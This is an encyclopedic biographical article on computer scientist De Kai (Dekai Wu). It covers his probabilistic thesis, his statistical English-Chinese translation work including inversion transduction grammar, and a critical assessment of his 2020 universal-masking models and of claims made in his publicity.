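# De Kai (Dekai Wu): from machine translation research to "Raising AI"

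## Education, academic posts and honours

De Kai is a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) who has worked since the 1980s on programs that process human language. His best-known research is on machine translation and includes inversion transduction grammar (ITG), his formalism for analysing a sentence and its translation together. He became known to a wider public through a 2020 campaign for universal mask wearing, a seat on Google's short-lived AI ethics council, and *Raising AI* (2025), a book that likens AI systems to children and their users to parents.

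De Kai's surname is Wu, but he uses only his given name professionally, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI scientist De Kai offers a new vision for ‘parenting’ AI* (2025). He still publishes research as Dekai Wu, and the computer science bibliography dblp lists him under that name on a 2025 conference paper about AI security.

### Career

De Kai earned a BS in computer engineering at the University of California, San Diego, in 1984 and was a visiting researcher at the Technische Universität München in 1986–87. He earned his PhD in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, held a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Toronto, and joined HKUST in 1992. He was a visiting researcher at Bell Laboratories in 1995 and at Columbia University in 1995–96, and in 2002 he completed a joint executive MBA from HKUST and Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management.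 He gives these dates on his university homepage, and HKUST repeats them in its staff profile, which still listed him as a professor in April 2026.

De Kai's earliest publications with the Berkeley group came out in 1987 and his thesis dates from 1992, so his doctoral work belongs to the later 1980s and the start of the 1990s. He cites the thesis, *Automatic Inference: A Probabilistic Basis for Natural Language Interpretation*, with that date in his 1992 workshop paper *Approximate Maximum-Entropy Integration of Syntactic and Semantic Constraints*. The *South China Morning Post* places his doctoral work in the early 1980s, which is too early because he did not finish his first degree until 1984.

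He wrote the workshop paper at Toronto, with a footnote announcing his move to Hong Kong that autumn, and thanked the Toronto research groups of Graeme Hirst, a computational linguist, and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer. This contradicts HKUST's statement, in a news release about one of his honours, that he joined its founding wave of faculty "directly from" Berkeley.

De Kai is also a Distinguished Research Scholar at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley. Neither his homepage nor the organisations that carry his biography give a start date for the post, but it appears to be current. Georgetown University's *AI Pioneer De Kai Urges Humans to ‘Parent’ Artificial Intelligence Responsibly*, a report on a talk he gave in October 2025, describes a joint appointment at HKUST and ICSI. His publisher's distributor, Penguin Random House, did the same in July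 2026, as did the speakers' bureau Speakers Connect, in looser words, in August 2026. Pages like these usually reuse a biography that the speaker or author supplies, so they are better evidence that he still uses the title than of what the post involves.

He has served on the executive committee of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and in 2007 he started an annual workshop on syntax, semantics and structure in statistical translation. At HKUST he has mostly taught programming, AI and language processing. Since spring 2020 he has also taught a course on AI ethics.

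### The Unix Consultant and the doctoral thesis

De Kai's doctoral research grew out of the Unix Consultant, or UC, a dialogue system that Robert Wilensky's group at Berkeley built in the 1980s. Newcomers to the UNIX operating system could get help by typing a question in ordinary English, and UC replied in English. Wilensky, Chin and colleagues explained in *The Berkeley UNIX Consultant Project* (1988) that the first module analysed the question's wording, and later ones inferred the user's goal, worked out a plan and composed the reply.

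De Kai designed the second module in the chain, which carried out "concretion", the step from what the words of a sentence convey by themselves to a more specific reading. For example, UC's language analyser could represent the question "How can I delete a file?" as a question about deleting, with a file as the thing to delete. But UC stored its instructions under file deletion, a narrower concept related to computer storage. The planner could not find the instructions until the concretion module had linked the question to that concept.

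HKUST has called UC a seminal system that led to technologies like Apple's Siri and IBM's Watson. Its builders aimed only for an extendible prototype and did not think they needed a product fit for real use. They wrote that having a separate mechanism for concretion, which was De Kai's module, was a "pragmatic concession" and that a more general inference program by Peter Norvig ought to replace it.

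UC relied on concepts and relations that people had entered. Like other such systems, it therefore had the problem of ranking the several readings that language usually allows. De Kai's 1992 paper gives the example of "coast road". The people he asked mostly took it to mean a road in or along a coastal area. A less popular reading was a road good for coasting. Nobody volunteered "a road leading to the coast", but everyone accepted that reading once they heard the phrase in a suitable sentence.

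Earlier programs often ranked readings with numerical weights, and De Kai objected that researchers chose these weights ad hoc. In his thesis he proposed using probabilities that could, in principle, come from a sample of past utterances and their eventual interpretations. Each probability would express how likely a concept or construction was to be useful to someone interpreting the language. He kept the older systems' structured descriptions, in which a phrase has parts, the parts fill roles, and one thing can fill several roles at once.

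Combining the two was the hard part. A knowledge base might hold a probability for "the noun *coast* means a seacoast" and another for "a compound of two nouns expresses containment". A full reading of "coast road" draws on several such fragments together, and many different sets of probabilities for the full readings are consistent with the same figures for the fragments. De Kai chose among them by the principle of maximum entropy. If *P*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*-th full reading, the principle selects the set of probabilities that agrees with every known figure and makes

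*H* = −Σ *P*ᵢ log *P*ᵢ

as large as possible. The quantity *H*, the entropy, measures how evenly the probability is spread, so the largest *H* adds the least information beyond what the knowledge base already contains. The thesis extended an existing method for solving this problem from flat lists of features to structured descriptions.

The number of possible readings grows too fast for an exact calculation, so in the workshop paper De Kai kept only a short list of candidate readings in detail and grouped the rest into a few "dummy" events. With seven candidates for "coast road", the method gave about 37 per cent each to "road in coastal area" and "road along coastline" and 6 per cent to "coasting road". When he swapped the probabilities for the two senses of "coast", as if English speakers used the word more often for coasting than for the seaside, "coasting road" rose to 68 per cent. This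 demonstrates the mechanism on one phrase, using mostly round figures that encoded qualitative facts about usage, but does not test how well the method interprets ordinary text.

Later biographies emphasize the thesis. COVID Collaborative, a US pandemic-response group, describes it as one of the first to argue for the shift to machine learning in language processing. The technology conference CogX makes a stronger claim, that it was among the first to "spur" that shift.

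There is some truth in the first version. De Kai published a probabilistic approach to language understanding in 1989, and his research included learning from examples before he finished his thesis. Wilensky's *Language Processing and Commonsense Reasoning*, a 1991 progress report from the Berkeley project, describes a family of methods for estimating probabilities from a set of examples and generalising beyond them. De Kai presented a paper on the same subject that year.

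But De Kai was not the only one applying statistical methods to language. He opened the 1992 paper by remarking that researchers had "recently rediscovered" these methods, and cited four works from 1990 and 1991. In *A Probabilistic Approach to Text Understanding*, Goldman and Charniak (1990) had already used probability theory to combine grammar, meaning and context in one framework, which is close to De Kai's own aim. He called their work a promising step and objected mainly that they had not said what their probabilities were a sample of. Goldman developed the approach in a second report in December 1990. In *Learning and inference in weighted logic with application to natural language processing*, Culotta (2008) wrote that statistical systems had replaced logic-based ones over the preceding two decades, which would mean the change was under way about four years before De Kai finished.

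The thesis was also only partly an argument for machine learning. People still had to supply the concepts and structures, and the numbers would come from data. De Kai looks more distinctive in thinking that statistical researchers were wrong to discard what linguists already knew about structure. Sixteen years later, Culotta criticised the field for having mostly given up the representational advantages of logic. De Kai in 1992 can fairly be called "an early contributor to probabilistic language understanding". The biographies give no evidence that other researchers took up his thesis, which would be needed to support the claim that it spurred the wider change.

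### Translation by rules and from examples

When De Kai left for Hong Kong, researchers could count words in large collections of text. But he noted in the 1992 paper that they still could not count meanings, because no one had a large body of text with full interpretations attached. Translation offers a way around this problem.

The older way to build a translation program is to write rules. Linguists compile a bilingual dictionary, describe the grammar of each language, and add instructions for turning the structures of one into those of the other. A rule-based system can be precise where its rules apply, but it takes a lot of labour to build. Linguists have to add more rules to handle exceptions and repeat much of the work for each new pair of languages.

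Statistical machine translation replaces most of those rules with probabilities, which a program estimates from a parallel corpus, a collection of texts paired with their translations. Hong Kong had a large one in the transcripts of its Legislative Council, which exist in both English and Chinese. Wang's 2012 newspaper profile of De Kai, *Linguist Teaches Machines the Mysteries of Language*, explains the method with the phrase "government building". In thousands of places where the phrase occurs in the English text, the same Chinese phrase occurs in the matching Chinese passage, so the two probably mean the same thing.

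A statistical system has to weigh how often two expressions occur together against how often each occurs without the other, and it does this for a whole vocabulary at once. Suppose an English word occurs in 1,000 passages. One Chinese word appears in 900 of the corresponding Chinese passages and almost nowhere else, while a second appears in 950 of them but also in nearly every other passage in the corpus. The first is the better candidate despite its lower count, because the second would seem to match any English word.

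The parallel corpus here is the training data, the examples a machine learning system learns from. A system trained on legislative debates learns the vocabulary of government and may have no translation for a cooking term. This dependence on the examples can also be useful. In 1994, De Kai and his colleague Xuanyin Xia reported that the translations their program learned adapted to the subject matter of the text.

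Parallel text also helps with the problem addressed in the thesis. A translator who puts "coast road" into Chinese must normally decide whether "coast" means a shoreline or a way of moving, and the Chinese wording shows which, so nobody has to label the meaning separately. De Kai told Wang that learning a grammar from English sentences alone is like tying a child to a chair, blindfolding it and making it listen to millions of them. A second language gives the program something to relate the sentences to.

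### The ACL fellowship and other honours

De Kai's main academic honour is his fellowship of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the international professional society for research on computers and human language. He was one of 17 people chosen in 2011, the first year of the fellows programme, which recognises members for their scientific work, service or outreach. The ACL cited his "significant contributions to machine translation and the development of inversion-transduction grammar."

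HKUST calls the 17 "Founding Fellows" because the ACL had never named fellows before, and Columbia Engineering similarly placed three of its professors in the "founding group". The ACL's own list has them as the 2011 fellows, so "founding" refers to the year of election and not to a separate rank. The first selection was still demanding, since the ACL could choose from everyone then active in the field. The others included Eugene Charniak, whose probabilistic work De Kai had discussed in 1992, and Robert Mercer, whom the ACL also cited for machine translation. Biographies that describe De Kai as one of "only 17" fellows worldwide are counting that first group, and the list had grown to 107 by December 2025.

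Other accounts also change the citation. The World Economic Forum biography attributes the honour to "pioneering contributions to machine learning of the relationships between different languages", and COVID Collaborative attributes it to foundational work that led to the translators of Google, Microsoft and others. The ACL's citation neither uses the word "pioneering" nor mentions commercial translators. The fellowship does not establish whether his research led to those translators.

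De Kai reports on his homepage that in 2015 Debrett's, the British publisher best known for its guides to etiquette and the peerage, named him one of Hong Kong's 100 most influential people, in the science category. The same year, the International Computer Music Association gave him a best presentation award for his music research, in which he treats musical styles as languages and trains programs to learn the relationships between them.

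## Machine translation research at HKUST

De Kai spent his first years in Hong Kong on SILC (statistical inter-lingual conversion), a statistical machine translation project for English and Chinese. His group first matched the sentences in the parallel corpus, then used the matches to learn a dictionary, and then worked on word order.

### Sentence alignment in the Legislative Council transcripts

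The council's translators usually translated each sentence as a single sentence, but they sometimes split a sentence or merged two. After a few such cases, the fiftieth English sentence no longer corresponds to the fiftieth Chinese one. Sentence alignment means working out which sentences match.

In 1991 William Gale and Kenneth Church aligned European texts using little more than sentence length, since long sentences tend to have long translations. De Kai suspected that this worked partly because the languages were related. English and French share many words of similar length, and similar grammar can also keep sentence lengths correlated. Chinese shares neither trait with English. Most Chinese words are one or two characters long and are written without spaces between them, so a program must decide where each word ends before it can count them. In *Aligning a Parallel English-Chinese Corpus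 Statistically with Lexical Criteria* (1994), De Kai called the field's reliance on Indo-European languages a "methodological flaw" and tested the method on Chinese.

He counted each Chinese character as two length units and each English letter or punctuation mark as one. In a sample of 142 hand-aligned sentences, each English character corresponded on average to 0.506 Chinese units. An English sentence of 100 characters therefore predicts a Chinese sentence of about 51 units, or 25 Chinese characters. For an English passage of length *l*₁ and a Chinese passage of length *l*₂, the program calculates

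δ = (*l*₂ − 0.506 *l*₁) / (0.166 √*l*₁)

A δ near zero means the Chinese passage is about as long as expected. The square root makes the same discrepancy count for less in a longer sentence. The program turns δ into a probability by assuming the values follow a bell curve. It then multiplies this by the general probability of that kind of match, which is 0.89 for one sentence matched with one and 0.089 for one matched with two. Finally, it picks the set of matches with the highest combined probability for the whole text.

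The Chinese lengths varied far more than those in the European data, and the values of δ did not closely follow a bell curve. De Kai tried the method anyway on a complete council session of 506 English and 505 Chinese sentences, and it found 86.4 per cent of the correct matches. Many of the errors were in the session header, a list of the members present and absent. The entries had similar lengths, so once the program slipped by one line, it could match dozens of names with the entries next to them at almost no penalty. Without the header, it found 95.2 per cent, close to the 96 to 98 per cent that other researchers had reported for English and French.

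De Kai then added a short list of word cues, such as the names of months and honours like "C.B.E.", which nearly always appear on both sides of a translation. This raised the result for the whole session to 92.1 per cent. All the gain came from the header, and the figure for the rest stayed about the same, at 95.0 per cent. He warned that the sample was very small and that the results depended heavily on the type of text. He had also restricted the corpus to close, literal translations, which ruled out most fiction. The study is good evidence that length matching can work between unrelated languages, but only for text of this kind.

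### Learning a dictionary

Once the sentences were matched, De Kai and Xuanyin Xia could look for matching words. *Learning an English-Chinese Lexicon from a Parallel Corpus* (1994) describes their method, a variant of one from IBM. The program begins by treating every Chinese word in a sentence as a possible translation of every English word in the matching sentence. It then calculates how often each pairing would occur if the current probabilities were right, adjusts the probabilities to fit those counts, and repeats both steps until the probabilities settle.

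After about 24 hours on a workstation, the program had learned translations for some 6,500 English words, with an average of 2.33 Chinese translations each. In a random sample, 95.1 per cent of the English words had at least one correct translation. When De Kai and Xia counted all the translations, weighted by probability, 86.0 per cent were correct. Some mistakes came from the subject matter. The program had trouble with "brain" because the word often appeared in "brain drain", and with "Her" because it mostly appeared in phrases like "Her Majesty's government".

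HKUST later stated that De Kai's engine learned to translate between Chinese and English "entirely by itself". This slightly overstates what this version did, because De Kai and Xia relied on a commercial Chinese word list to divide the text into words. They acknowledged that this part of the system did not adapt to the corpus.

### Inversion transduction grammar

Machine translation often has to reorder words as well as translate them. Chinese normally puts "at home" before the verb, so "I ate rice at home" becomes "I at-home ate rice" word for word. De Kai devised inversion transduction grammar (ITG) to handle such differences, and gave the main account of it in *Stochastic Inversion Transduction Grammars and Bilingual Parsing of Parallel Corpora* (1997).

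An ordinary grammar builds a sentence out of smaller phrases. An ITG builds a sentence and its translation together, so each phrase *B* has an English side *B*₁ and a Chinese side *B*₂. There are two ways to join a phrase *B* to a phrase *C*:

- The straight rule, [*B C*], keeps the same order in both languages. It produces *B*₁*C*₁ in English and *B*₂*C*₂ in Chinese.
- The inverted rule, ⟨*B C*⟩, reverses the order in Chinese only. It produces *B*₁*C*₁ in English and *C*₂*B*₂ in Chinese.

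The example needs both rules:

| Step | English | Chinese order |
|---|---|---|
| [ate rice] | ate rice | ate rice |
| ⟨[ate rice] at-home⟩ | ate rice at home | at-home ate rice |
| [I ⟨[ate rice] at-home⟩] | I ate rice at home | I at-home ate rice |

Earlier grammars of this type had only the straight rule. Cohen, Simmons and Smith (2010) noted in *Products of Weighted Logic Programs* that these grammars do badly on real translations because a verb phrase and a prepositional phrase often come in opposite orders in the two languages, as they do here.

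Swapping neighbours lets an ITG put three phrases in any order, and four phrases in 22 of the 24 possible orders. If the English phrases are numbered 1 to 4, the two missing Chinese orders are 2-4-1-3 and 3-1-4-2. In both, no two phrases that are neighbours in English are still neighbours in Chinese, so the ITG has no pair to join first. De Kai called these arrangements "inside-out" and could not find a real example in his English-Chinese data.

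The restriction gets tighter as the number of phrases grows. An ITG allows 8,558 of the 40,320 possible orders of eight phrases, or about 21 per cent, and fewer than one in 5,000 of the orders of sixteen. De Kai considered this a good trade-off. A verb and the phrases that depend on it seldom make up more than four units, so the grammar is flexible where languages differ most and still rules out wholesale scrambling.

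Søgaard (2008), in *Range concatenation grammars for translation*, reported that inside-out arrangements occur frequently in many hand-aligned parallel corpora. De Kai had limited his hypothesis to languages like English and Chinese, which have fairly fixed word order and few inflections, and his data came from literal government translations. Søgaard's finding therefore counts against ITG as a general account of translation more than against its use on the council transcripts. When a pair of sentences did not fit, De Kai's program left a few words unmatched and continued.

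The restriction also makes the calculation manageable. To parse two sentences of *n* words together, a program compares every stretch of one with every stretch of the other. Each sentence has roughly *n*² stretches, which makes *n*⁴ pairs. For each pair, the program tries about *n* places to divide the English and *n* to divide the Chinese, so the time grows as *n*⁶. Doubling the length of both sentences multiplies the work by 64, compared with 8 for ordinary parsing of one sentence. De Kai found this practical for analysing a corpus, where the results are not needed immediately.

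He tested a minimal ITG that had no knowledge of English or Chinese grammar apart from the learned dictionary. On council sentences of up to 30 words, 80 per cent of the phrase boundaries it marked in English and 78 per cent of those in Chinese were correct. He also reported 96.3 per cent accuracy in matching words, after excluding errors caused by gaps in the dictionary and by loose translations. These made up about 92 per cent of all the errors, so accuracy on the full set of words must have been much lower. De Kai wrote that ITGs "remain inadequate as full-fledged translation models".

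### The 1996 translation algorithm

Joint parsing starts with two sentences, whereas a translation program has only one and must find the other. IBM researchers had proposed in 1990 that, given a Chinese sentence *c*, the program should choose the English sentence *e* that makes

Pr(*c* | *e*) × Pr(*e*)

as large as possible. The first term measures how well *e* accounts for the Chinese, and the second measures how plausible *e* is as English. IBM's model let words move anywhere in the sentence, which left an enormous number of candidates to search. In De Kai's earlier system, one sentence took hours.

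In *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Statistical Machine Translation* (1996), De Kai allowed only the reorderings that an ITG permits. His new program usually took less than a minute per sentence. Its running time grew as *n*⁷, whereas the time for joint parsing grew as *n*⁶. Three of the seven factors of *n* came from the possible positions where each Chinese stretch began, ended and divided. The other four came from the first and last English words of the two pieces being joined, which the program tracked to check that the words where the pieces met made plausible English.

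Liang Huang, Hao Zhang and Daniel Gildea cut this to *n*⁶ in 2005 by joining the pieces in two steps. The program first combines one piece with the English word that will come next to it and stores the result, then attaches the other piece, so neither step involves all seven choices at once. *Searching for More Efficient Dynamic Programs* (Vieira, Cotterell and Eisner, 2021) lists this improvement among the standard speed-ups in language processing.

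De Kai's group judged 68.2 per cent of a random sample of short translations correct, about the same as the 67.5 per cent for the slow method. They counted a translation as correct if the English conveyed the right meaning, ignoring word endings and small function words. The program's output was rough. Where the council's own English had "Our prosperity and stability underpin our way of life", the program produced "Hong Kong's stabilize boom is us life styles's pillar." The paper established that the program was much faster with no real loss of accuracy, though accuracy was modest with both methods.

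### The "86 to 96 per cent" figure

Wang wrote in the 2012 newspaper profile that De Kai had been finding "86 to 96 per cent accuracy rates" between English and Chinese translations for at least a decade. These rates are well above the 1996 figure of 68.2 per cent, but they probably measure something else.

The closest match is in the 1994 alignment study. Of the one-to-one sentence pairs the program proposed, 86.1 per cent were correct when it used length alone and 96.1 per cent when it also used word cues. Other possible sources are De Kai and Xia's range of 86.0 to 95.1 per cent for their dictionary and the 1997 ITG paper, which contains both an 86 per cent figure for the dictionary and the 96.3 per cent for word matching. Wang did not identify the source, so the question remains open. These figures measure how well a program found matches in text that people had already translated, or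 the quality of the dictionary it learned from them, not the accuracy of new translations.

### Word senses and the MEANT measure

De Kai later worked with his student Marine Carpuat on ambiguous words, a problem he had studied in his thesis. In 2005 they reported that adding a strong Chinese program for word sense disambiguation, which uses context to choose between the meanings of a word, made no significant difference to a statistical translator's output. Researchers had long assumed that such programs would improve translation.

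They then had the program choose between the translation system's candidate translations of whole phrases, instead of between dictionary senses of single words. *Improving Statistical Machine Translation Using Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007) reported that this raised scores on all their Chinese-English test sets, according to all eight of the automatic measures they used. The two results are compatible, because context did help once the program was making the choices that the translation system actually had to make.

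BLEU, the most common of those automatic measures, counts the short runs of words that a translation shares with a human version. A translation can share most of its words with the human version and still reverse who did what to whom. In *Evolution of MT with the Web*, Boitet, Blanchon and colleagues (2009) complained that researchers kept using BLEU to measure quality even though it did not correlate well with human judgement.

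De Kai and another student, Chi-kiu Lo, designed MEANT to check for this. It compares the events in the two versions and the roles that people and things play in them. In 2011 they reported that HMEANT, a variant in which people labelled the roles, had a correlation of 0.43 with human judgements of whether individual sentences conveyed the right meaning, compared with 0.20 for BLEU. The correlation fell to 0.34 when a program labelled the roles, so part of HMEANT's advantage depended on manual labelling.

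### The 1995 web service

HKUST credits De Kai with "the world's first public web translation service", launched in 1995. Wang claimed more narrowly that SILC handled the first web translations from English to Chinese. Both accounts appeared more than 15 years after the launch and came from De Kai's university or from a profile based on an interview with him.

The broader claim is probably wrong. Boitet and colleagues wrote that Systran, a translation system built mainly on hand-written rules, was the first on the web, in 1994. They didn't say what the public could do with it, but their paper was a general history of the field, and they had no obvious stake in SILC's place in it.

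CompuServe also offered machine translation early, but to subscribers of its dial-up service rather than on the web. According to Language Industry Monitor's *CompuServe likes Online MT* (1995), the American online service announced automatic translation of forum messages in September 1994, and by early 1995 its members could pay to have their own texts translated. Babel Fish, the free translator that made web translation widely known, opened on the AltaVista search site in December 1997, two years after the date given for SILC.

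The narrower claim is more plausible, and none of these services contradicts it, since CompuServe offered only European languages. But Wang overstated the case by writing that no one else was studying English and Chinese by computer at the time. The University at Buffalo's *New Software Translates Chinese to English, "Understands" What It Translates* (1995) announced a graduate student's translation system that November. The university mentioned use on the web only as a possibility, which is consistent with De Kai being ahead in web translation.

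De Kai also tried to make a business of web translation. In his talk *The WWW Helps Machine Translation*, Martin Dürst used the website of De Kai's company, iSilk, as his example of two-way translation between English and Chinese. According to the South China Morning Post's *Translation software developer opts for business of licensing of technology*, the company later closed its free site and licensed the technology to other websites, starting with Hongkong.com.

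### Influence on Google Translate and later systems

HKUST called De Kai's service, SILC, "a predecessor" of Google Translate and Babel Fish, which is fair if it only means that SILC came earlier. Some of De Kai's publicity goes further and claims that SILC "spawned" Google Translate, which implies that one led to the other. Babel Fish cannot have descended technically from SILC, because it ran on Systran's much older software.

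Google Translate used statistical methods, as SILC had, but its methods had a different and well-documented source. Franz Och, who led the work at Google, had developed a phrase-based approach with Hermann Ney in Germany, which they described in *The Alignment Template Approach to Statistical Machine Translation* (2004). Their program learned translations of whole phrases, along with local changes in word order. Both Och and De Kai built on IBM's earlier work, which is enough to explain the resemblance. De Kai's research may well have influenced people at Google, as it influenced the wider field. But neither HKUST nor Wang cites any shared code, staff or licence, and without such evidence "spawned" is unsupported.

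When it announced the ACL fellowship, HKUST called ITG the mathematical basis of "most present-day state-of-the-art machine translation systems". This claim is better founded, because one leading family of systems did rest on very similar mathematics. In 2005 David Chiang had introduced hierarchical translation, which uses phrases with up to two gaps. The program fills the gaps with smaller phrases and either keeps or swaps their order, the same choice an ITG offers.

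Phrase-based systems like Och and Ney's were at least as prominent and did not need a grammar, although some researchers used ITG to limit how far phrases could move. *A Survey of Word Reordering in Statistical Machine Translation* (2015) cites both De Kai's 1996 algorithm and his 1997 paper, alongside many other ways of handling word order. Outside research, Boitet and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that most translation systems in use were still largely hand-built. ITG underlay one major type of research system and contributed to another, but it is an exaggeration to say that it underlay most systems.

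Neural networks replaced all of these methods within a few years. Google began using one for Chinese-to-English translation in 2016. A neural translator converts the source sentence into numbers and generates the translation piece by piece, without a separate dictionary or a grammar for word order. It still usually learns from parallel corpora, so sentence alignment is still useful. ITG is now mainly a problem in algorithm design. *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2026) uses it as a test case for a program that looks for faster versions of existing algorithms.

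## The 2020 campaign for universal mask wearing

In spring 2020 De Kai turned from language research to the spread of Covid-19. He and four co-authors argued for universal masking, meaning that 80 to 90 per cent of people should wear masks in public. They based the argument on two computer models and a comparison of 38 countries and regions.

### De Kai's part in the campaign

De Kai used the slogan "Masks4All" for his online simulator, but others started the movement of that name. It began in the Czech Republic, where the author and speaker Petr Ludwig released a video on 14 March urging people to wear masks to protect others, according to the Harun Farocki Institut's *Masks4ALL*. Jeremy Howard, an Australian data scientist, took up the campaign in English, and his *Washington Post* article of 28 March went viral. The movement's own history lists 11 founders and several other contributors,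 but not De Kai.

De Kai belonged to a separate group that came out of a Covid-19 discussion forum started by the economist Guy-Philippe Goldstein. Goldstein set the goals of the study and analysed the policy data. Alexey Morgunov, a computational biologist, ran the SEIR simulation. De Kai built the agent-based simulator and wrote the first draft with Anna Rotkirch, a Finnish population researcher. Vishal Nangalia, a London doctor, contributed medical expertise and helped design the model. HKUST called De Kai a co-convenor, which fits this division of work better than the news site ZME Science's term, "chief architect".

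In a white paper dated 7 April, *Universal Masking to Restart Society and Save Lives*, De Kai, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) urged governments to require or recommend masks on public transport and in public spaces. They wanted the public to wear cloth masks until there were enough medical ones for everyone. Two weeks later, the same five authors described both models in more detail in *Universal Masking is Urgent in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (De Kai, Morgunov and colleagues, 2020). HKUST's *The preventative role of mask-wearing* (2020) places the white paper second, but the dates show that it came first.

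The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended cloth face coverings on 3 April, before the white paper could have influenced its decision. Betuel reports in *Inside the global social media movement* that Ludwig thought Howard's article had probably prompted the CDC to reconsider. De Kai had supported masks in a March talk on AI and cognitive bias.

### The SEIR model

An SEIR model moves people through four states: susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered. Morgunov's version also included deaths, and it simulated 67,000 people, each representing 1,000 people in the UK. Each simulated person had about 13 close contacts in normal life, four under social distancing and two under lockdown.

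A susceptible person's daily risk of infection was roughly

β × [*p* × (infectious share of the population) + (1 − *p*) × (infectious share of close contacts)]

β measures how easily the virus spreads, and *p* is the weight given to contact with people outside the circle. The group set *p* at 0.2 for social distancing and 0.02 for lockdown. In the model, people became infectious an average of about five days after exposure and stayed infectious for about 12 days.

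The group assumed that a mask halves the transmission rate, β, for the person wearing it. Average transmission would therefore fall by 40 per cent if 80 per cent of people wore masks, and by a quarter if half did.

Each scenario started with 1 per cent of people infected and a lockdown from 24 March. In the masking scenarios, people began wearing masks in April, while the lockdown was still in force. These are the deaths the group projected for a population the size of the UK's:

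| Masks | Measures after 31 May | Projected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | Social distancing | Over 1 million |
| 50 per cent of people | Social distancing | 240,000 |
| None | Continued lockdown | 180,000 |
| 80 per cent of people | Social distancing | 60,000 |

In the model, masking half the population prevented more than 760,000 deaths. Increasing that to 80 per cent prevented another 180,000 and was enough to end the epidemic. These figures are hard to reconcile with the abstract, in which De Kai and colleagues wrote that masks have "minimal impact" when half the population or fewer wear them. Their conclusion was closer to the results. It said that at 50 per cent, infections would "decline substantially", but probably not by enough to prevent a second wave.

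The totals are unreliable. A projection of 60,000 deaths in the UK corresponds to only about 60 deaths in the simulation, and the group quoted a single total for each scenario even though the model involves chance. The group projected over a million deaths with slightly less than half the population infected, which implies that more than 3 per cent of infected people would die. Most estimates of the real rate were around 1 per cent or lower. A death rate that is too high inflates all four totals, so the comparison between scenarios is more useful than any one figure.

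### The agent-based model

De Kai's own model follows 200 individuals, shown as dots moving around a square. Each dot moves to a random destination nearby, then picks another. A dot can catch the virus when it comes close to an infectious one. De Kai tuned the movement and the infection distance until an epidemic without masks followed the SEIR model's curve, so the two models are not independent evidence of how fast the virus spreads.

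The agent-based model treats masks in more detail. Each mask blocks 70 per cent of the virus its wearer breathes out and 70 per cent of the virus the wearer would otherwise breathe in. If both people in an encounter wear masks, 30 per cent of 30 per cent gets through, or 9 per cent. The group compared four scenarios, each lasting 300 days:

| Share wearing masks | Masks start on | Effect on infections |
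|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | Day 0 | Excellent suppression |
| 90 per cent | Day 50 | Significant suppression |
| 50 per cent | Day 50 | Not much |
| 90 per cent | Day 75 | Not much |

Timing matters because masks cannot undo infections that have already happened. On day 0 of the model, 1 per cent of people already have the virus, which in the UK would be about 670,000 people. A country could therefore reach the day-50 deadline much more than 50 days after its first case.

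The weak result at 50 per cent masking is puzzling. If people meet at random, the average encounter passes on about 42 per cent as much virus when half the population wears masks as it would without masks, and about 14 per cent as much when 90 per cent do. Masking the first half of the population therefore prevents more transmission per encounter than masking the rest, and De Kai and colleagues did not explain why it had so little effect.

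Chance may be part of the answer, because the group illustrated each scenario with only one "typical" run. Only two of the 200 dots had the virus at the start, so a few encounters could change the course of an epidemic. The group warned that chance plays a significant role and that users need to look at several runs. De Kai's online version made that easy, with sliders for the number of people wearing masks and the quality of the masks. The simulation demonstrated well how masks could slow an epidemic, but four runs are little evidence for a threshold at 80 per cent or a deadline at day 50.

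### The comparison of 38 regions

To check the models against real outbreaks, the group compared 38 wealthy countries and regions, using cases detected between 23 January and 10 April. They counted a region as successful if its cases grew by less than 12.5 per cent a day, or if new cases had fallen by more than 60 per cent from their peak. Cases grew by an average of 5.9 per cent a day in regions with both a masking culture and an early masking policy, and by 17.2 per cent in countries with neither.

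De Kai and colleagues reported a "near perfect correlation" between early universal masking and success. Their data support only one direction of this. All nine regions with a masking culture met at least one of the two criteria. But Estonia, Australia, Norway and Luxembourg did too, and the group listed no masking policy for any of them:

| Country | Daily growth in cases | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|
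| Estonia | 10.0 per cent | 69.4 per cent |
| Australia | 13.9 per cent | 77.7 per cent |
| Norway | 14.5 per cent | 61.0 per cent |
| Luxembourg | 17.0 per cent | 63.2 per cent |

Slovakia, Slovenia and Austria also qualified, with masking policies that started only in the second half of March. So by its own criteria, the group was wrong to say that every region that handled Covid-19 well had universal masking.

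Even the nine early successes are weaker evidence than they look. Three of them, Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, were under the same national government. The comparison omits Hubei, the Chinese province where the pandemic began and which had a severe lockdown. Singapore counted as a masking region, but until 5 April its government advised only people who felt unwell to wear masks. Its cases had still grown by just 6.8 per cent a day.

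The group had survey figures for Hong Kong, where more than 97 per cent of people said they wore masks when going out. For most other places, they inferred high mask use from culture and policy. They acknowledged that "other unobserved factors" might affect the correlations. Betuel similarly noted that mass testing and other policy differences could explain the gap in a popular chart of countries with and without masks.

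De Kai was less careful in public. In July 2020 he told the University of California that there was a "100 percent correlation" between early universal masking and successful suppression (McMillan, 2020, *The science is in*). He claimed the same correlation between failing to adopt it and "an out-of-control spread". The four countries without a masking policy are counterexamples to the second claim.

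### Reach and the "one-twelfth" figure

The work reached politicians and officials in at least two countries. Rotkirch sent the white paper to the Finnish parliament and asked that members of the Committee for the Future receive it before they considered her formal statement. In the United States, the transparency group American Oversight asked Idaho for its evidence on mask mandates. In February 2021 the governor's office released a copy of the research paper with highlighted passages, according to the group's *Completed Public Records Request* (2021). There is no sign that the research changed policy in either case.

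Other outlets also covered the study, and HKUST highlighted articles in *Forbes* and *Vanity Fair*. VentureBeat's *AI models suggest that masks can significantly reduce spread of coronavirus* mistakenly gave 67,000, the size of the whole simulated population, as the number of people infected at the start. In *Coronavirus infections would plunge if 80 percent of people wore masks*, Ciaccia (2020) told Fox News readers that the study had not yet been peer-reviewed.

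The coverage included the claim that infections would fall to one-twelfth if 80 per cent of people wore masks. *Vanity Fair* published this figure in May 2020, according to OutKick's *Data From 2020 On Mask Usage Provides Yet Another Example*. ZME Science also used it and quoted from De Kai's interview with *Vanity Fair*.

The figure is in neither the white paper nor the research paper. It does not follow from the projected deaths either, since they fall from over a million to 60,000, which is less than one-sixteenth. It could have come from a run of the simulator, but nobody can check it without the settings for that run.

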